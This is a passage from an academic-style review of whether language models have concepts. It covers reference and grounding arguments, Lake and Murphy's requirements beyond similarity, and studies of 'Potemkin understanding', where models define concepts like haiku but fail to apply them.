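Mandelkern and Linzen accept that meaning requires reference, but deny that reference requires experience. They imagine Luke, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano comes from a false sentence he has read, that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he is referring to Peano even though his belief is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose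 use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, most people can refer to elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because they rely on experts who can.

The text used to train language models comes from the same community, so a model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. Whether the word refers to him depends on whether a model counts as part of the community. Some people would say that it can't because it has no intention to refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a speaker doesn't need an intention based on correct beliefs. Luke means to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he still refers to Peano.

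If they are right, reference has little to do with how well a model matches people. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model whose similarity ratings match people's very poorly could still refer to penguins without knowing much about them.

A third reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Pavlick, is that researchers should examine whether models' representations have the structure that grounding should provide. Doing so would be informative if grounding is a matter of structure. But in the Twin Earth thought experiment, what happens inside two people's heads can be the same while their words refer to different liquids, so looking inside a model can't settle every question about reference.

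The octopus test applies fully only to models trained on text alone. A model trained on labelled photographs may well pick out a coconut, but photographs may not be enough of a connection to the world, since the model still can't taste or lift a coconut.

### What word meanings must do beyond similarity

Lake and Murphy accept that the models of 2020 predicted word similarity fairly well, but argue that similarity is not enough to explain how people use words. A 1973 study mapped mammals by their rated similarity, and the map's two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory the animals are. Knowing where a sheep falls on such a map doesn't help anyone recognise a sheep or tell it from a goat. Lake and Murphy therefore list five things that knowing what words mean must make possible.

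| What people can do | Example | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a scene or understand a description | Saying that a knife is in the wrong place | A captioning model saw a suitcase on top of a car whose bonnet was open |
| Choose words to suit their goals | Asking for a knife to cut the butter | Booking systems had goals but relied on stock phrases |
| Follow instructions | Picking up a knife carefully | A model trained on targets in all other directions never reached one to the south-west |
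| Combine concepts in new ways | Understanding "apartment dog" | GPT-2 agreed with people on 7 of 15 combinations |
| Change their beliefs because of what they hear | Learning that dolphins are mammals | BERT classed "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird |

We can learn little about current models from results this old, and newer evidence is better for some of the requirements than for others.

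Models now describe photographs well enough that using their own descriptions usually improved their similarity ratings in the study by Ogg and colleagues. Lake and Murphy set a harder test, with pictures of animals sheltering under leaves or flowers. An image classifier typically ranked "umbrella" below 180 other labels for these pictures, though people can easily see why the word fits. The recent studies of similarity judgements don't test whether a model can recognise an object's function in this way.

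**Choosing words to suit goals.** *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes coding agents that write changes to a program and then review them. These agents combine fluent language with a goal, which the booking systems and chatbots of 2020 did not. But people give them the goal, and Lake and Murphy wanted words to come from a speaker's own desires as well as plans. Tests of concepts can't show whether a model has desires.

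Models now routinely follow written instructions, and Mancoridis and Hitzig found that badly formed answers were rare in their tests. It is harder to judge from the evidence on concepts whether models can follow physical instructions. Models' ratings of movement match people's only weakly, but we can't infer from this whether a model could guide a robot's hand to the handle of a knife rather than the blade.

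**Combining concepts.** Among other mistakes, GPT-2 rated rust as more typical of new saws than of ancient ones. Repeating the same 15 examples with a current model would prove little, because Lake and Murphy published the human answers and the model may have seen them in training. They suggest made-up combinations such as "cactus pig" as a better test. Bolik and colleagues studied adjectives with nouns in newer models, but they measured which internal components stayed active, not whether the models understood the phrases.

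**Changing beliefs.** Models can learn from text in a prompt, as they did with Imel and Zaslavsky's invented colour words, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change their weights. A person who is corrected about unicorns usually remembers the correction, whereas a model can use it only while that text, or a saved note about it, remains in its input.

Lake and Murphy's main point holds regardless of how well current models do. We can't tell from a similarity score whether a model can do any of these five things, so we need separate evidence to show that it can.

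### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model can explain what a haiku is and still fail to recognise one, whereas a person who can explain it can usually recognise one too. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

The paper treats an understanding of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and calls the correct function f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, fairly regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, can therefore show that a person understands the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f\* on the keystone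 questions but differs from it on other examples. If this happens, exams designed for people are not valid tests of models.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples they were given. (The paper reports this as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.)

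The study has no human comparison group, as the forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out. This matters because the argument depends on people being able to use the concepts they can define, and the post notes that students can memorise definitions without being able to apply them. The assumption is plausible for haiku, but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from an online forum. The post's author still expects people to make fewer errors than the models did.

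Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models represent concepts in consistent but mistaken ways or in conflicting ways. They asked each model to produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then to classify them in a separate prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example and 52% of the editing tasks. Its errors look more like consistent misunderstandings, or trouble with the tasks themselves, than like conflicting representations of the same concept.

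Some apparent misunderstandings may also be slips. In one example from the paper, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. The answer was correct, so the model's mistake was in checking it. A person who understands what cousins are could also lose count of the generations.

Mancoridis and Hitzig later ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their earlier ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

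| What the model produced and then checked | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A property | 0.77 |
| A list of true examples | 0.60 |

GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the 2025 study, came close to perfect agreement on several of these tests. The two studies used different concepts and questions, so a model's consistency depends on what researchers ask. Some of the inconsistency is random, since about 8% of results differed from the most common one when the researchers repeated the tests with identical prompts. Scores can also be too high, because a model that tends to answer yes will often approve its own examples whether or not it understands them.

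A model can also be consistent about a concept and still have it wrong, like a person who always gives a haiku lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. In a medical test of ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. Ten models is a small sample, though, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

These studies didn't test everyday concepts such as robins and hammers. Researchers could test these by asking a model to define a hammer and then to pick out the hammers from descriptions of unfamiliar tools. A control group of people would show whether the gap between defining a concept and applying it is unique to models.

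### Which claim each argument affects

Relabelling the robin as a car doesn't affect the predictive claim, because the same numbers still predict the same human judgements. The text's human origin and doubts about whether the model's words refer to anything don't make the predictions less accurate either. But the gap between defining a concept and applying it does limit the claim, because a model that predicts how people define haiku may not predict which poems they will accept as haiku.

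That gap matters more for the representational claim. If a model rejects its own examples, its answers probably don't all come from one stable organisation of concepts, much as GPT-3's poor similarity ratings didn't seem to come from the same organisation as its features. Relabelling doesn't affect this claim either, because the claim is only that the model's concepts are related to one another as people's are. Learning from human text would only explain where that organisation came from.

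How strongly each argument bears on the knowledge claim depends on what a concept requires. If conceptual role is enough, reference matters less, and the most serious evidence against models is their failure to use concepts they can define. If a concept must be connected to the things it is about, feature lists and similarity ratings cannot show whether a model has it. The evidence would have to come from how the model's words get their reference, or from what the model can do when it encounters one of those things, such as a penguin.
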